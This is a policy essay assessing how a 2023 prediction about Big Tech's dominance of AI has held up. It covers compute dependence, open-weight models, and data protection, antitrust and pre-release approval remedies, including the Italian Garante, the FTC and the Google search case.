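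Bargaining power usually belongs to whoever is harder to replace, so open-weight models don't clearly support Barnett. They increase competition among models, but they also make any particular model easier to replace, and running them still requires servers from companies like Amazon. A free model three months behind the best therefore threatens OpenAI and Anthropic more than Amazon.

In July 2026, for example, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). It had an excellent model but could not meet demand. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days, which would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. That could spread Kimi much further, but a company with spare servers could then earn money from a model that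 Moonshot had paid to develop.

Amazon's release of Ergo makes sense in the same way. A company that sells computing can afford to give a model away if people rent its servers to run it. But Amazon's incentives are mixed, because it also owns a valuable stake in Anthropic, which benefits from charging for closed models.

Anthropic's accounts also suggest that computing suppliers have the stronger position, even over a company with one of the best models in the world. Fortune reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

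Both developers have some power because they can now choose among cloud providers, and Microsoft would suffer badly if OpenAI failed. The evidence favours AI Now's view about who is in the more secure position, but several companies share that position and compete for the same customers.

### How the 2023 prediction has held up

Heikkilä was right that computing would matter and that startups would keep depending on Big Tech for it. Even the most successful startups have committed to years of payments, in amounts far larger than any in her article, and Big Tech companies own large stakes in them.

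She was less right about data. DeepSeek and Moonshot got within months of the best models without owning Google's search records or YouTube. The AI Now Institute notes that many people believe DeepSeek trained its model partly on the output of OpenAI's o1. If so, a newcomer can get some of the benefit of a leader's data without having the data.

Heikkilä's prediction of further concentration doesn't fit the market for models, where OpenAI's early lead has given way to competition among several developers. It fits the market for computing power better, although it is much clearer that spending has risen than that Big Tech's share has.

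OpenAI and Anthropic now also belong among the few powerful companies, though they still depend on others for servers. In the 2023 debate, they appeared mainly as startups that needed help. They now have great influence over the customers and software companies that use their models, and OpenAI competes directly with its largest backer.

Nvidia belongs there too, though Heikkilä doesn't mention it. It is the leading supplier of the chips that most developers and cloud providers need, and Barnett counts 61 AI firms it has invested in. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which gives them some protection from Nvidia that smaller companies lack. The arrival of three strong companies outside Big Tech may somewhat reassure people who worried in 2023 about Google, Microsoft and Amazon in particular, but it does little to fulfil Heikkilä's hope of a more democratic technology, because the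 new companies are also very large.

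## The remedies she reported and what became of them

Of the three remedies in Heikkilä's article, only enforcing competition law directly addresses concentration. Requiring proof that a model is fit for release addresses harmful products, and a monopolist could meet that standard as easily as a startup, perhaps more easily. Data protection law can serve either purpose, depending on whose data collection it limits.

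### Enforcing data protection law

Myers West argued in The Algorithm that data policy is also AI policy, because today's AI depends on massive amounts of data. The AI Now Institute reasons that if data gives large companies an edge over rivals, limits on collecting it should shrink that edge. It wants strict data minimisation rules, under which companies may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose.

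One objection is that privacy rules can favour companies that already hold users' data. Suppose a large company has 100 records on each person, 80 from its own services and 20 bought from data brokers, while a startup has 5 of its own and the same 20 from brokers. The large company has four times as much data. If regulators ban the broker trade, it has sixteen times as much (80 against 5), even though everyone's privacy has improved. AI Now accepts that this can happen and gives the example of Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to limit tracking by other companies in the Chrome browser. AI Now expected the plan to hollow out Google's competitors while Google went on collecting data directly.

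AI Now proposes combining privacy and competition enforcement, and also limiting what companies collect through their own services. In the example, adding a cap of 10 records per person to the broker ban would cut the large company's lead to two to one. But a regulator would have to decide how much data a search engine or an email service needs. A cap on new collection also wouldn't affect AI models that companies have already trained on the old records.

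Heikkilä used Italy as her example of data protection law at work. After press reports of a data breach at ChatGPT, the Italian data protection authority, known as the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI on 30 March 2023 from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April, a week before Heikkilä's article, it suspended the ban and ordered a list of changes. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The changes benefited users but hardly affected OpenAI's market position.

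In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It had concluded, among other things, that OpenAI had started training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. The fine was worth $15.6 million, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, or less than a sixth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, annulled the whole decision.

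The court considered only whether the Garante could punish OpenAI, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, but Ireland's regulator recognised its Irish subsidiary as one on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened its formal case. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland.

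It isn't clear that anyone will now take up the allegations against OpenAI. They survive, and the Irish regulator will presumably deal with them, according to the law firm commentary in ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). But *Establish, Then Escape*, a critique by legal scholars, argues that perhaps no regulator can punish what OpenAI did at launch, because Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's subsidiary there, which Ireland recognised only after the conduct was over. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had published a final decision on that period by March 2026.

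Even a successful fine would have been an odd way to weaken Big Tech, because OpenAI would have paid it. If the Garante had stopped OpenAI from training on scraped personal data, companies with their own stores of searches and emails would probably have benefited.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has come closer to what Myers West had in mind, mostly without fines. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025, with clearer notices and better ways to object. In August 2024 the commission went to court to stop the social network X from training the Grok chatbot on EU users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

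On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced a bigger concession in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). Several global technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could reach, and they have now promised not to. A startup can't scrape private messages, so their promise limits an advantage that comes from owning a popular service. But the commission doesn't name the companies, and for now it is relying on their promises.

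### Enforcing competition law

In April 2023 Heikkilä reported that the FTC under Lina Khan was hinting at antitrust investigations. The agency began with a study, ordering Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet in January 2024 to supply information about their partnerships. It published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

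FTC staff used confidential documents to confirm the "circular spending" between cloud providers and developers, and suggested that it may help a cloud provider limit its losses. They also found that the deals gave cloud providers sensitive information about their partners, including finances, customer usage and how the developers build their models. The cloud providers might be able to use this information in their own competing models. This concern is more specific than Heikkilä's about access to computing, and outsiders would have had great difficulty documenting it.

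Khan said in the FTC press release that partnerships like these "can create lock-in". Her staff wrote only that the deals "could" raise the cost of switching providers or affect rivals' access to computing and engineers, and they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, inherited lawsuits against Meta and Amazon and continued an investigation of Microsoft that began under Khan. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the FTC's questions were about how Microsoft licenses its software, particularly in connection with its cloud business. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the agency was also questioning at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. The FTC is investigating whether Microsoft illegally monopolises parts of business computing with its cloud software and AI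 products, including Copilot. The press had reported no resulting lawsuit by early December.

Some of what worried the FTC's staff has changed without a lawsuit. For example, Microsoft loosened its hold on OpenAI in April 2026. Regulators' scrutiny may have encouraged the change, but OpenAI's demand for computing power explains it at least as well.

The Italian competition authority has moved against Meta over how it built its Meta AI chatbot into WhatsApp, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access* describes. That case is about reaching customers, which Heikkilä's article doesn't discuss.

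### How the Google search case came to cover AI

The most substantial US court order on competition in AI so far came from a lawsuit about web search. Lima-Strong (2025) writes in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* that when the Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, little suggested that AI would become a major factor in the case. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and he issued a final judgment on remedies in December 2025. The judgment sets up a six-year framework, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

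The Department of Justice announced that the order forbids exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google must also give rivals some of its search index and some data on how people use its search engine. Sharma (2026) explains in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that default contracts can last only a year and that only companies that meet certain conditions get the data.

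A startup can't scrape this data for itself. In 2023, AI Now complained that Microsoft was threatening to withhold Bing's search data from rivals, and here a court ordered a larger company to share its own. But the order conflicts with data minimisation, because it sends records of people's searches to more companies. Privacy and competition regulators would have to resolve that conflict together, as AI Now recommends.

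Mehta refused to order a sale of Chrome, and he let Google keep paying companies such as Apple for non-exclusive placement of its products, including Gemini. According to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*, he wrote that no rival had taken market share from Google, but that AI technologies "may yet prove to be game changers". So in this case, generative AI is both a market that Google might capture and a technology that might end its monopoly in search.

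Neither side accepted the result. Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported in February that the Justice Department and a group of states are appealing for stronger remedies. Google filed its own brief in May, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026).

Critics of the remedies point to Gemini's growth. Its share of the consumer chatbot market rose from 7% in December 2024 to nearly 30%, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*. Barnett's figure of almost 6% for December 2025 covers only the United States and may measure use differently. The app has 950 million monthly users, almost as many as ChatGPT, and Apple has chosen Gemini for its assistant, Siri. The group, which campaigns against monopolies,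 thinks Google is extending its power in search to AI.

The same numbers also support the case against antitrust intervention. The International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank generally sceptical of such intervention, has warned that over-enforcement would keep strong rivals out of AI markets. Google is such a rival, since few other companies could afford to challenge OpenAI. If regulators had kept Google out, OpenAI would probably have a larger share today.

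The Open Markets Institute, another anti-monopoly group, worries more about acting too late. In *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, Hanley and von Thun call for immediate action and argue that regulators already have the tools. *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that regulators need to learn from their earlier failure to rein in Big Tech. The Google case is good evidence for worrying about delay, because the final judgment came more than five years after the lawsuit was filed, and appeals followed. At the same pace, a lawsuit filed today over an AI partnership would reach judgment in early 2032.

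The think tank's warning applies more strongly to some measures than to others. Google could still offer chatbots under a ban on exclusive contracts or an order to share data. A rule that stopped cloud companies from building models or investing in startups would remove competitors, so it needs much better evidence.

### Making companies prove that models are fit for release

The Biden administration was considering audits of AI products after launch. Myers West told Heikkilä that this left the public and regulators to find the harms, and that companies should have to prove their models were fit before releasing them. The AI Now Institute compares this proposal with the rules for food and medicine. It is also skeptical of the business of selling audits, since nobody has agreed on how to audit an algorithm or even on what counts as harm.

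That complaint also applies to AI Now's own proposal. A company can't prove that a model is fit without a standard of fitness, and a regulator who can't define harm for an audit can't define it for an approval either. The comparison with medicine is of limited help, because a drug company tests a drug for particular conditions, while people use a chatbot for almost anything.

The EU has adopted part of the idea. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must notify the European Commission but don't need its permission to release a model. AI Now had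 urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose models, and it largely got what it wanted.

The Act is stricter about "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must show that these systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them, although they usually do the checking themselves. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed on changes to the Act that matter most for industrial AI and products that other laws already cover, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026).

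The liability law that Heikkilä mentioned would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI, but governments couldn't agree on it, and the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A revised product liability law does cover software, and EU countries must apply it from 9 December 2026.

No US law requires AI models to be approved before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for advanced models, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but neither that bill nor the two other major proposals in Congress had become law by then. The FTC can investigate only unfair or deceptive conduct, usually after the fact. It announced an investigation of AI developers in September 2026, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs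 for potential consumer harms* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that in October the agency sent the two companies demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Ferguson has said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, which is close to Myers West's position. But this is a consumer protection case about two developers, and it doesn't address the market power of their cloud providers.

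Approval could even protect the largest companies, because it is a fixed cost, like training. If approval cost $20 million per model, it would add 2% to the costs of a developer that had spent $1 billion on training. A small company that had spent $1 million adapting an open-weight model would have to pay twenty times that amount for approval. Tech Policy Press warns that AI rules on their own might entrench incumbents "by regulating smaller players out of existence", and calls for action against monopolies alongside them.

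A threshold like the EU's avoids most of this. If only the most expensive models need approval, the cost falls on developers who can already afford to train one, and it adds little to what they have to spend anyway. Delay is harder to deal with, since a newcomer waiting for approval has no revenue from an older model. Some people may accept a more concentrated market in return for safer models. Heikkilä doesn't raise that choice, because she presents all the remedies she reports as ways to stop concentration.

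### What the article left out

The AI Now Institute didn't think enforcing existing law would be enough. It wanted Congress to pass a package of antitrust bills that had lapsed in January 2023, three months before its report. These would have given regulators stronger powers over large technology platforms. Heikkilä doesn't mention the bills in her article, perhaps because Myers West was stressing what regulators could do without waiting years for new laws.

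AI Now also wanted regulators to consider data when reviewing mergers, and to make companies prove that some mergers wouldn't harm competition. The second proposal applies the idea of proof before release to mergers. The US agencies published new merger guidelines in December 2023, with a lower threshold for calling a market highly concentrated. But the large companies have mostly bought minority stakes in AI developers or hired their staff, so rules designed for takeovers may fail to cover much of this activity.

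The most drastic remedy is structural separation, which would stop a company that owns essential infrastructure from competing with the customers who depend on it. A strict version might make Google choose between renting out computing and developing Gemini, and make Microsoft and Amazon sell their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Myers West wrote a Financial Times piece whose headline urged authorities to "break up AI", but Heikkilä's article reports only Myers West's call to enforce the law.

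Separation would remove the conflict of interest that the FTC's staff described, in which a cloud provider can see a customer's confidential information while building a rival product. It would also cut developers off from their richest investors, and might take Gemini away from the company that pays for it. The warning about keeping strong rivals out is most persuasive when applied to separation. Rules on confidential information might solve much of the same problem with fewer drawbacks, if regulators could detect violations.
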